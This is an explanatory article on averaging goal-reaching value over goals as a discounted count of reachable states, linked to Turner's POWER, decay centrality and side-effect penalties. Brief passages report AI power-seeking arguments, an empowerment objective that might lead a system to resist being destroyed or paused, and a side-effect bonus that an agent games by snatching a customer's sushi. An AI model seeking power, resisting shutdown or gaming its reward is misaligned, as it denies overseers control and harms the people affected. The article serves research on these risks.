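# Averaging goal-reaching value over goals as a measure of reachable options and power

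## States, goals and the value of reaching them

Averaged goal-reaching value measures how much an agent could do from its current situation, without requiring us to know what it wants. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Each goal is to reach one particular state of the agent's surroundings. We work out how well the agent could do at each goal if it acted as well as possible, then take the average. Up to a constant, that average is a discounted count of the states the agent can reach, and it is closely related to some formal definitions of power.

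Much of the demand for a numerical measure of power comes from worry about AI. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each suggested that a highly intelligent system would tend to seek power whatever its final goal, since power helps with nearly anything. Critics reply that this wrongly attributes human drives to machines. The dispute is hard to settle without a definition of power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and makes this exact in a mathematical model of decision-making. In a 2023 note on a companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner stands by the narrow technical claims but calls the essay "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. This criticism concerns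 predicting how trained systems behave, and leaves open whether the definition is a good one.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) apply the measure to humans to design an objective under which an AI system would protect and spread human power. Because human goals change and may be impossible to identify, the system considers how wide a range of goals each person could attain, without forming beliefs about what any particular person wants. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), presents this as a possibly safer alternative to maximising an external reward, though it lists "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among the behaviours that could emerge, and asks for independent red-teaming.

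Another use of averaged goal-reaching value is to stop a robot from breaking things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an agent a bonus for staying able to complete a later task that nobody has specified yet. Every state is equally likely to be that task's goal, so the basic form of the bonus is averaged goal-reaching value, apart from a scaling factor. A robot that smashes a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so its bonus falls.

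### A hall, three rooms and a pit

All this work uses one model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A small example world has five states: a hall H, three rooms A, B and C, and a pit P.

```
A <--> H <--> B <--> C
       |
       v
       P
```

The agent can walk both ways between H and A, between H and B, and between B and C. It can also drop from H into P, but it cannot leave P. It can stay put anywhere.

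A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation. In Pac-Man it would be the whole game screen, and here it is the agent's location. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in a state. At H it can stay, walk to A, walk to B or drop into P, while at P it can only stay. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. In the five-state world every action always succeeds, but the model could also include a wet floor that sends the agent into the pit one time in ten on its way to B. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference at H whether the agent came from A or B.

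A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "from A go to H, from H go to B, from B go to C, and otherwise stay". A rule could also change over time or depend on the past, but Farahmand (2025) notes in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that neither helps when the agent can observe the actual state.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, say 3 to C, 1 to A and 0 to the rest, and the agent receives that number for each step it spends there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. The *optimal value* of a state is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve starting from that state.

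With the rewards just given and γ = 0.9, an agent in H that walks to A and stays there collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of 9. If it goes through B to C and stays there, it collects 24.3. No policy does better, so 24.3 is the optimal value of H. If γ is 0.2 instead, going to A is better, with a value of 0.25 against 0.15 for C, because the discount from the extra step outweighs C's higher reward.

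The discount factor γ can be read as the chance of continuing at each step, with a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends. The discounted value of reaching a goal is then the probability of getting there before the end, as *GTRL* (2026), a paper on learning to reach goals from recorded behaviour, explains. For example, an agent in H that heads for C with γ = 0.9 has to survive two steps, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Krakovna and colleagues also treat γ as the chance of continuing. This reading suits a measure of ability better than the usual one, impatience, which Farahmand illustrates with a cookie that most people would rather have today than next week. Heitzig and Potham instead discount people's goals because a goal can become irrelevant before the person attains it.

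### One goal at a time

The rewards of 3 and 1 were arbitrary, and an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants has no basis for choosing them. The observer can instead consider many goals, each as simple as possible. For a goal state g, the *indicator reward* is 1 at g and 0 at every other state. If C is the goal, the agent earns 1 in C and 0 in H, A, B and P.

Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an algorithm for an agent whose goal keeps changing. A related paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes "goals of achievement", which give a positive reward at the goal and zero elsewhere, and points out that discounting then favours actions that reach the goal sooner. Single-state goals are crude, but Krakovna and colleagues defend them by arguing that harder tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has kept each of two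 vases intact can also do a job that needs both.

An indicator reward does not specify whether the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) distinguishes the two cases. If the run ends there, the value behaves like a measure of distance. If it continues, the value behaves like a scaled probability of finding the agent at the goal in future. Both interpretations are in use, and confusing them causes problems, so they need separate symbols.

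Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, stop the run: the agent receives 1 on first reaching g and nothing afterwards. The best it can do under that rule is its *goal-reaching value*,

V_g(s) = max over policies of E[γ^T],

where s is the starting state, T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, and E stands for the expected value. If the agent never reaches g, γ^T counts as 0. If it starts at g, T is 0 and the value is 1.

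Turner and colleagues let the run continue after the agent reaches g, so the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays there. The best achievable value from s is then the *occupancy value* U_g(s), the maximum expected discounted number of steps spent at g.

The shortest route from the starting state H to the goal C runs through B and takes two steps. Any detour makes T larger and γ^T smaller, so V_C(H) = γ². The occupancy value counts the arrival and every step after it, so U_C(H) = γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, V_C(H) is 0.81 and U_C(H) is 8.1.

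The agent can't reach the hall from the pit, so V_H(P) = 0. Dropping from the hall into the pit takes one step, so V_P(H) = γ. Goal-reaching value is therefore not symmetric, and a world with one-way doors will usually have pairs of states like this. For goal C, the values from all five starting states are as follows.

| Start | Fewest steps to C | V_C | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
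| B | 1 | γ | 0.9 |
| H | 2 | γ² | 0.81 |
| A | 3 | γ³ | 0.729 |
| P | never | 0 | 0 |

In a deterministic world, V_g(s) is γ raised to the length of the shortest path from s to g. Path lengths add, so values multiply. Jeon and Lee use the resulting inequality, V_g(s) ≥ V_w(s) × V_g(w) for any intermediate state w. Going from A to C through H gives γ × γ² = γ³, which equals V_C(A) because H lies on the shortest path. Going from H to C through A gives γ × γ³ = γ⁴, which is less than V_C(H) = γ² because A is a detour.

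Keeping a separate value function for each goal soon becomes unwieldy. A *goal-conditioned value function* is a single function V(s, g) of both a state and a goal. In the five-state world it is a table with 25 entries, including V(H, C) = γ² and V(P, H) = 0. Larger worlds need an approximation, and in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks to provide one. They hoped that nearby goals would have similar values, as nearby states do, so that a network could estimate values for state-goal pairs it had not been trained on. In one test they trained a network only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and its values still guided an agent to goals in the fourth.

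### Power as an ability

Whether any of these numbers measures power depends on what power is, and theorists have never agreed on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long-running split between those who define power as power *over* people and those who define it as power *to* do things. Max Weber took the first view, defining power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. So did Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes took the second view, defining power as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good. Hanna Pitkin, who also took this view, traced the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean "to be able".

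The *dispositional view*, a version of power-to, holds that power is an ability to bring about a range of outcomes, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Steven Lukes, who accepted this view after arguing against it, calls power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". Goal-reaching value also measures an ability that may go unused, because V_g(s) is the maximum over policies and does not depend on the policy the agent follows. An agent that never leaves the hall still has V_C(H) = γ².

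Ability in this sense also depends on where the agent is. Turner's essay gives the example of money, which lets its owner do many things on Earth but would be little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

Four formal accounts of power start from the dispositional view that power is something an agent has before it acts, but they measure it differently. Turner and colleagues average optimal value over many reward functions and rescale the result to get a quantity they call POWER. A simpler account counts the agent's options. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is the most information an agent's choices could carry to its future state. Heitzig and Potham add up how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, with extra weight on reliability.

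Lukes once objected that power-to hides the conflict in power, since people exercise power over other people. Amy Allen and the later Lukes reply that power over others is a special ability, the ability to impose one's will. A Markov decision process can represent this ability by including other people's behaviour in the transition probabilities and treating the other side's having given way as a state to reach. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think power-to and power-over are too different to combine. Iris Marion Young objects more fundamentally that power is a relation and exists only in action, so it is a mistake to treat it as something people possess in greater or lesser amounts. If she is right, we should expect no function of an agent's state to measure power. The formal accounts contain no answer to this objection beyond starting from a different conception of power.

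Even on the dispositional view, V_g does not fully capture power. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert ties power over an outcome to the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine *whether* it occurs. V_g does not measure whether the agent can also avoid the outcome. An agent in the pit cannot leave, yet it has V_P(P) = 1, the highest possible value for the goal of being in the pit. An agent in the hall can choose whether to enter the pit, but its value for the same goal is only γ.

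## Why the average over goals is a discounted count of reachable states

The value for a single goal is a poor guide to how well placed an agent is, as the pit shows. The total over all goals is a better guide. For a starting state s, the *discounted count* K(s) is the sum of V_g(s) over every state g. Dividing K(s) by the number of states, |S|, gives the averaged goal-reaching value. Since |S| is the same for every starting state, the total and the average rank starting states in the same order.

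### Sorting the goals by distance

In a deterministic world V_g(s) is γ^d(s,g), where d(s, g) is the length of the shortest path from s to g, or 0 if no path exists. Adding up over goals gives

K(s) = Σ_g γ^d(s,g).

Goals at the same distance contribute the same amount, so we can collect them. Let n_k(s) be the number of states whose shortest distance from s is exactly k. Then

K(s) = n_0(s) + n_1(s)γ + n_2(s)γ² + n_3(s)γ³ + …

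This is a count of the reachable states, where a state k steps away counts as γ^k of a state. The term n_0(s) is always 1, because the agent is already in its own state. From the hall, three states are one step away (A, B and P) and one is two steps away (C), so K(H) = 1 + 3γ + γ². With γ = 0.9, K(H) = 1 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 4.51.

| Start | K | With γ = 0.9 | Average over the five goals |
|---|---|---|---|
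| H | 1 + 3γ + γ² | 4.51 | 0.902 |
| B | 1 + 2γ + 2γ² | 4.42 | 0.884 |
| A | 1 + γ + 2γ² + γ³ | 4.249 | 0.850 |
| C | 1 + γ + γ² + 2γ³ | 4.168 | 0.834 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that starts in H, B, A or C can reach all five states. The counts for these four starting points are close because only the lengths of the trips differ. The pit's count is much lower because an agent there can't reach four of the five states, so those states add nothing to the sum.

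As γ approaches 1, every power of γ approaches 1 and K(s) becomes the plain number of reachable states, which is 5 for the hall and the rooms and 1 for the pit. When γ is slightly below 1, K(s) is roughly the number of reachable states minus (1 − γ) times the total distance to them, so distance breaks ties between states that can reach equally many states. The total distance is 5 from H and 9 from C, so at γ = 0.99, K(s) is about 4.95 at H and 4.91 at C. As γ approaches 0, every term vanishes except the one for s itself, and K(s) approaches 1 everywhere.

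In the five-state world the order H, B, A, C, P holds for every γ between 0 and 1, but in other worlds the order can depend on γ. Suppose state X has exits to three dead ends, while state Y has a single exit to a junction that leads to ten dead ends. Then K(X) = 1 + 3γ and K(Y) = 1 + γ + 10γ², so X ranks above Y only when γ is below 0.2. Anyone who uses K to compare two states therefore has to specify γ, which sets how far ahead they are looking.

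### Counting against a random deadline

K(s) also has an exact reading as an expected number of states, with no fractions of a state involved. If γ is the chance of continuing at each step, the number of steps the agent gets, D, is a random deadline with

P(D = k) = (1 − γ)γ^k, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Since P(D ≥ d) = γ^d, each goal's value γ^d(s,g) is the probability that the agent has time to reach it. The expected number of events that happen is the sum of their probabilities, even when the events depend on one another, as they do here (any deadline that leaves time for C leaves time for B). Summing over goals therefore gives

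K(s) = expected number of states reachable from s by the deadline.

For the hall with γ = 0.9, the deadline is 0 with probability 0.1, in which case only the agent's current state is in range. The deadline is 1 with probability 0.09, which puts four states in range, and 2 or more with probability 0.81, which puts all five in range. The expected number of states in range is 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.51, as before.

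This reading also makes γ easier to choose. The average deadline is γ/(1 − γ) steps, so the agent gets nine steps on average when γ is 0.9 and ninety-nine when γ is 0.99.

### The same formula in network theory

The economist Matthew Jackson proposed a nearly identical quantity in 2008 for measuring how central a person is in a social network, and called it *decay centrality*. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, define it as the sum over distances ℓ of δ^ℓ times the number of nodes at distance ℓ, where δ is a decay parameter between 0 and 1. The idea is that information or influence fades as it travels. Decay centrality leaves out the node itself, so with δ = γ,

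K(s) = 1 + decay centrality of s.

The limits agree too. As δ goes to 1, decay centrality measures the size of the connected part of the network that contains the node, and as δ goes to 0, it becomes proportional to the node's number of neighbours. *On Decay Centrality* (2016) shows that, for small enough δ, a node with more neighbours than another always has the higher decay centrality. This is why X beats Y at low γ. Centrality Zoo's encyclopedia entry *Decay centrality* also has a counterpart of the random deadline. It supposes that each move along a path succeeds with probability δ, and interprets the measure as the expected number of nodes that can reach a given node by shortest paths.

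That interpretation counts journeys towards the node, while K counts journeys away from it, as a measure of an agent's options must. The two counts are the same in a friendship network, but they can differ when some moves are one-way. With γ = 0.9, the pit's decay centrality is 0 counting outward journeys and 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.249 counting inward ones. The inward value is the highest in the five-state world, since the agent can fall into the pit from anywhere else. The hall and B come next with 2.61.

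Bloch and colleagues also prove that a node's score must be a constant multiple of a discounted sum like the one above if it meets four conditions. The score must depend only on how many other nodes lie at each distance, never fall when one of those numbers rises, be additive, and treat more distant nodes in the same proportions as nearer ones. The researchers describe additivity as a strong and narrow condition that people had been assuming without saying so, and they decline to judge whether it is appealing. For K, additivity means that the hundredth state at a given distance adds as much as the first. Someone who thinks that a hundred similar rooms give an agent little more than ten do is rejecting additivity and needs a different formula.

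### A separate journey for each goal

Each V_g(s) is the value of the best policy for goal g alone, and the policies for different goals conflict. The best way to reach either A or B from the hall is to walk there immediately, but the agent cannot do both on its first step. So K(H) = 4.51 does not mean that an agent leaving the hall will visit 4.51 states before its deadline.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose the agent has to collect everything on one journey, with a reward of 1 on its first visit to each state and the usual discount for delay. From the hall, the best tour goes to B and C, comes back through the hall to A, and returns to the hall before dropping into the pit. It first visits H, B, C, A and P after 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7 steps. With γ = 0.9 the total is

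1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.590 + 0.478 ≈ 3.78.

Going to A first gives 3.76. A tour can never score more than K(s), since it cannot reach any state sooner than a shortest path would, and it scores exactly K(s) only when it reaches every state that early. In a one-way corridor of five rooms, walking from the first room to the end does this, and scores K = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 ≈ 4.10. The hall therefore has a higher K than the corridor (4.51 against 4.10) but a lower best tour score (3.78 against 4.10). K correctly ranks the hall first as a measure of what the agent could choose to do, but it would be the wrong measure for a delivery robot that has to make every stop.

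The delivery robot's problem is also much harder to solve. Blum, Chawla and colleagues (2003) call it Discounted-Reward TSP, after the travelling salesman problem, in *Approximation Algorithms for Orienteering and Discounted-Reward TSP*. An ordinary Markov decision process gives a reward every time the agent enters a state. To reward only the first visit, the state must also record where the agent has already been. With five locations, the agent's position and a visited-or-not record for each location make up to 5 × 2⁵ = 160 combinations, and each further location more than doubles the number. Blum and colleagues therefore leave out chance and one-way moves, and settle for an algorithm that guarantees a tour worth at least about a seventh of the best one. Computing K(s) in a deterministic world takes only a search outwards from s that marks the states one step away, then two steps away, and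 so on. Each goal can be handled separately because time spent reaching one does not delay reaching another.

### When the agent is paid for staying

If the agent receives a reward for every step it spends at the goal g, its best value is the occupancy value U_g(s). The agent earns nothing until it reaches g, after T steps. From then on, its expected reward is that of an agent starting at g, discounted by γ^T. So for any fixed policy, the expected discounted time at g is E[γ^T] multiplied by the expected discounted time at g for an agent starting there. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove this identity in *Learning Temporal Distances*.

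Now let the agent choose its policy. How it travels to g affects only E[γ^T], and what it does at g affects only the time it spends there afterwards. If it has to leave g for a while, the quickest way back is again the best one. It can therefore make both factors as large as possible with one policy, and

U_g(s) = V_g(s) × U_g(g).

For example, U_C(H) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The factor U_g(g) depends on how well the agent can stay at the goal after reaching it. If g is *holdable*, meaning the agent can choose to remain there with certainty, then U_g(g) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the agent could never stand still in the hall, the best it could do would be to alternate between the hall and a room, for a value of 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 5.26. A state that the agent can pass through only once, such as the moment a firework goes off, has U_g(g) = 1.

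Summing U_g(s) over goals therefore gives a weighted version of K(s), in which a holdable state can count ten times as much as a fleeting one. If every state is holdable, the weights are equal and the sum is K(s)/(1 − γ), which ranks states in the same order as K(s). From the hall, the sum is 45.1. If the agent could not stand still in the hall, K(H) would still be 4.51, since no shortest path involves waiting, but the sum of occupancy values would fall to about 40.4. Rewarding the agent once suits goals it only has to achieve, like delivering a parcel, while rewarding it at every step suits conditions it has to maintain, like keeping a room warm. Rewarding every step is awkward in one respect, because it also rewards returns to g that the agent did nothing to bring about.

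Myers and colleagues use the identity in the other direction. They want a measure of distance between states that works when moves are uncertain. Occupancy alone does not provide one, because it can give a state a non-zero distance from itself. Dividing by the occupancy from g fixes this and gives V_g(s), whose negative logarithm is a distance for which a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct trip. The inequality V_g(s) ≥ V_w(s) × V_g(w) therefore still holds when moves are uncertain.

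Occupancy also shows why the agent needs a different policy for each goal. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, contrast the optimal value for each goal with the discounted time an agent spends in each state under one fixed policy. That time always sums to 1/(1 − γ) over all states, since the agent is in exactly one state at every step. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10 whether the agent starts in the hall or the pit, and whatever its policy is, so averaging over states would not distinguish the two. The hall's 45.1 exceeds 10 only because the agent could behave differently for different goals. In the pit it can behave in only one way, so its total is exactly 10.

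Blier and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, the value of any reward function is a weighted sum of the discounted times spent in each state. Optimal values for single goals do not combine in that way, because each goal can have a different optimal policy. If both A and C give a reward of 1 per step, an agent in the hall can get 9 by going to A and staying there. Adding U_A(H) = 9 to U_C(H) = 8.1 would give 17.1, which no policy can achieve. POWER therefore cannot be worked out just from how well an agent can reach each state, because its reward functions may give rewards in many states at once.

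### What changes when moves can fail

In a random world, T varies from one attempt to the next, so V_g(s) depends on both how likely the agent is to reach the goal and how long it takes. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two goals. The agent is certain to reach the first in two steps, so its value is 0.9² = 0.81. It reaches the second in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does, so its value is also 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two goals contribute equally to K, although the first involves only a short wait and the second has a 10% chance of never being reached.

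Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prove that as γ approaches 1, V_g(s) approaches the best achievable probability of ever reaching g. Raising γ therefore separates the values of the two goals, with the sure goal's value rising to 1 and the risky goal's only to 0.9. In the limit, K(s) is the sum of the best achievable probabilities of reaching each goal, so it need not be a whole number.

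Suppose the floor between the hall and B is wet, and one attempt in ten to cross from the hall lands the agent in the pit. V_B(H) drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and V_C(H) from 0.81 to 0.729, while the other three goals keep their values. K(H) falls from 4.51 to 4.339. As γ goes to 1, K(H) approaches 4.8 instead of 5.

When moves are certain, a shortest path is the best plan for any deadline, but when moves are uncertain, the best plan can depend on the deadline. For example, an agent might be able to reach a goal for certain in three steps, or in one step by a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise strands it. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is better, at 0.729 against 0.45, but an agent told that it had only two steps left would take the shortcut. V_g(s) is therefore the best chance of arriving before a deadline that the agent does not know, and K(s) is the sum of those chances over goals.

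Krakovna and colleagues compute V_g(s) in a random world recursively. The value is 1 at the goal, and anywhere else it is γ times the highest expected value of the next state that any action gives. In the dry five-state world, an agent in the hall that is heading for C compares the values of the states it could be in next, which are 0.81 if it stays, 0.729 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for P. It chooses B, so the value of the hall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

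### Paying an agent to keep its options

Before Krakovna and colleagues proposed their bonus for staying able to do later tasks, a common way to discourage needless damage was to reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state. But many tasks require irreversible actions. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after the first egg it can never return to the start, so the reward no longer discourages further damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

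A sum over all states does reflect how much damage the agent has done. Suppose a room holds n intact vases, and the agent can only break one per step or leave them alone. The number of states k steps away is then the number of ways to choose k of the n vases, so the discounted sum K is (1 + γ)^n. With γ = 0.9 and two vases, K is 3.61 while both are whole, 1.9 once one is broken and 1 once both are. Each breakage divides K by 1.9, regardless of how many vases are already broken.

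In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues penalised the average *fall* in V_g compared with the agent doing nothing, rather than rewarding the average itself. They ignored any rises, so gains could not cancel losses. Breaking the first of two vases lowers K by 1.71, because the agent is now closer to the states with broken vases and the rise in V_g for those states offsets part of the loss. Counting only the falls gives 1.9.

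In its basic form, the 2020 bonus adds

β × D(s) × K(s)/|S|

to the agent's reward in state s. Here β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't, which is the chance that it ends at this step and an unknown new task begins.

An algorithm can estimate the bonus without going through every goal. It draws a goal at random, simulates the best policy for that goal from the current state, and records γ^t if the policy reaches the goal in t steps, or 0 if it runs out of time. It then averages over several draws, and Krakovna and colleagues used ten. In the five-state world, every draw from the hall would give a number between 0.81 and 1, so ten draws are plenty. From the pit, four draws in five would give 0 and the rest 1, so the estimate would be much noisier.

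The simulation requires a good policy for any goal that comes up, so the experiments compared exact tables of values with a learned goal-conditioned value function. The learned function used one small network for the current state and another for the goal. Each network turned its input into five numbers, and the function combined the two sets to estimate the value. The agent stored 100 states it had visited, and after every move it updated its value estimates for ten goals picked from them.

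The five test worlds were small grids. In one, a vase stood on the shortest path to the agent's goal. In another, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push wedged the box permanently in a corner. In two puzzles, the agent had to collect two or three coins with boxes in the way, and the coins vanished when collected, so finishing the task was itself irreversible. In the last, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer, and the undesirable behaviour was taking the dish off the belt. The table gives the average number of undesirable acts per episode at the end of training.

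| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Averaged goal-reaching value, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Averaged goal-reaching value, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With exact values, the plain average prevented all the damage in the vase, box and two-coin worlds. The ability to return to the start helped only in the vase world, the only one where the agent could do its job without doing anything irreversible. The learned version did damage more often, but far less than an agent with no bonus.

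The sushi column shows the bonus causing harm. K falls when the customer eats the sushi, because every state in which it is still uneaten becomes unreachable, so the agent protected its bonus by taking the food away. K is still an accurate measure here, since the agent does lose options when someone else eats. The harm comes from rewarding the agent for preventing that loss. Even a very simple environment can create this incentive. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two states and a one-way move between them. If that move happens by default, an agent whose bonus weights both goals equally does better by staying put.

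The remedy is to compare the agent's state s with the state s′ that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced by now. In a deterministic world, the agent's reward for each goal is then the smaller of V_g(s) and V_g(s′). By default the customer eats the sushi, so V_g(s′) is 0 for every goal in which it remains uneaten, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. Interference fell from 1 to 0 with exact values and from 0.64 to 0.05 with learned ones, while the damage figures in the other worlds did not change. The proof that this removes the incentive covers only deterministic worlds. Someone also has to choose the default policy, and the choice is not obvious for a machine that has no harmless way of doing nothing.

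Even with this correction, the options counted are the agent's own. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) averages value functions that may belong to other people or machines that will act in the same place later. At the end of its task, the agent receives a reward for the value it expects these others to obtain from the state it leaves behind. If each value function is V_g for some goal of a single other agent, and all the goals are equally likely, this expected value is the other agent's K(s)/|S|.

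### The cost of counting

A full table of V_g(s) has 25 entries for the five-state world and a million for a world with a thousand states. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that their exact method was unworkable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggested using a set of representative states instead of all of them. Averaging over a sample of goals takes less computation, but the agent still has to learn how to reach each sampled goal.

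Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, raise the same objection: the computation grows with the square of the number of states. They used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent moves among living patterns of cells. A full table for even one billion states would have 10¹⁸ entries. Instead of covering all the goals, they penalised changes in the agent's optimal value for a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network had produced from random exploration. In one of the game's tasks, their agent earned 98% of the reward earned by an agent without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. They suggest that this is because optimal values for different reward functions tend to rise and fall together, so destroying a pattern lowers most of them at once. If that holds widely, a handful of goals may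 be enough to detect a large loss of options, although they would not reproduce the count.

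## Power as average optimal value

The discounted count K(s) was introduced as a sum over single-state goals. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which leads them to a closely related quantity. The optimal value V_R(s) measures how well an agent in state s could do if its goal were to collect the rewards in R. The average of V_R(s) over many reward functions should measure how well the agent could do at goals in general.

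To compute this *average optimal value*, the observer needs a probability distribution over reward functions. One simple choice gives each state its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Another picks one of the indicator rewards at random. The average depends on this choice and on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change the goal, but it doubles that goal's weight in the average.

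### From average value to POWER

Turner and colleagues find two faults in the plain average. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. With independent uniform rewards, an agent in the pit expects 0.5 per step whatever it does, for a total of 0.5/(1 − γ). That is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although the agent is equally stuck in both cases. Their definition repairs both faults:

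POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the first step. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent can get from the next step onwards, with nearer steps counting for more. For the pit it is 0.5 at every γ.

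With independent uniform rewards, the pit's POWER is 0.5, because the agent collects the pit's reward at every later step and that reward averages 0.5. An agent with no choices averages 0.5, so only the excess over 0.5 reflects control. Subtracting R(s) can change the order of states only if the expected reward is higher in some states than in others. Here it subtracts the same 0.5 from every state's average value.

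Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the expected value of the highest reward across all states. It equals that value when the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. They also prove that if the agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. A far-sighted agent therefore gains or loses little POWER by making a move it can immediately undo.

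### The link to the discounted count

Suppose R is equally likely to be any of the |S| indicator rewards. When the goal is g, the optimal value V_R(s) is the occupancy value U_g(s), so the expected value of V_R(s) is the sum of U_g(s) over all goals, divided by |S|. The expected value of R(s) is 1/|S|, the chance that the agent starts at its goal. If every state is holdable, the sum of U_g(s) is K(s)/(1 − γ), and so

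|S| × POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (K(s)/(1 − γ) − 1) = 1 + (K(s) − 1)/γ.

POWER and the discounted count rank states identically because the right-hand side rises with K(s), and γ and |S| are the same for every starting state. With γ = 0.9, the hall has K = 4.51, so its POWER is (1 + 3.51/0.9)/5 = 0.98. The pit has K = 1, so its POWER is 1/5 = 0.2. POWER is 0.96 at B, 0.922 at A and 0.904 at C.

In a deterministic world, the formula becomes

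|S| × POWER(s) = 1 + n_1(s) + n_2(s)γ + n_3(s)γ² + …

This is the same count as before, except that every state other than the agent's own counts as one step closer, because POWER leaves out the first step. The hall's POWER is below the maximum of 1 only because C is two steps away. As γ approaches 0, K(s) approaches 1 for every state, but |S| × POWER(s) approaches the number of states the agent can occupy at the next step: 4 from the hall, 3 from B, 2 from A or C, and 1 from the pit.

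When some states are not holdable, the weights U_g(g) differ between goals, and K and POWER can rank states differently. For example, suppose an agent can wait in a garden or in a library. From the garden it can set off one of three fireworks, each lasting a single step, and must then go home permanently. From the library it can enter either of two reading rooms and stay. With γ = 0.9, K is 4.51 for the garden and 2.8 for the library, but |S| × POWER is 2.2 for the garden and 3 for the library. As γ approaches 1, a state that the agent can visit only once stops contributing to POWER, since one step makes no difference to a long-run average.

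### Rewards in many states at once

With rewards drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, every state has some value, not just a single goal state. A very far-sighted agent cares only about where it ends up. If it can reach exactly k states and stay in any of them, it will settle in the one with the highest reward. The chance that all k rewards are below x is x^k, so the highest has an expected value of k/(k + 1), which is the agent's POWER as γ approaches 1. With indicator rewards, POWER in this limit is k/|S|, the chance that the goal is one of the k states. The table compares the two in a world of 100 states.

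| States the agent can reach and hold | POWER, indicator rewards | POWER, independent uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.990 |

With indicator rewards, each extra reachable state adds 1/|S| to POWER, but with uniform rewards the gains shrink quickly. If the agent can already reach k states, a new one helps only if its reward exceeds all of theirs. This happens with probability 1/(k + 1), and the new reward then exceeds the best of them by 1/(k + 2) on average. The second state therefore adds 1/6 to POWER and the hundredth adds 1/10,100. An agent with uniform rewards can usually find something nearly as good as its favourite, whereas an agent with an indicator reward gets nothing from any state but its favourite. Someone who thinks that a hundred similar rooms are little better than ten could therefore keep the definition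 of POWER and change only the reward distribution.

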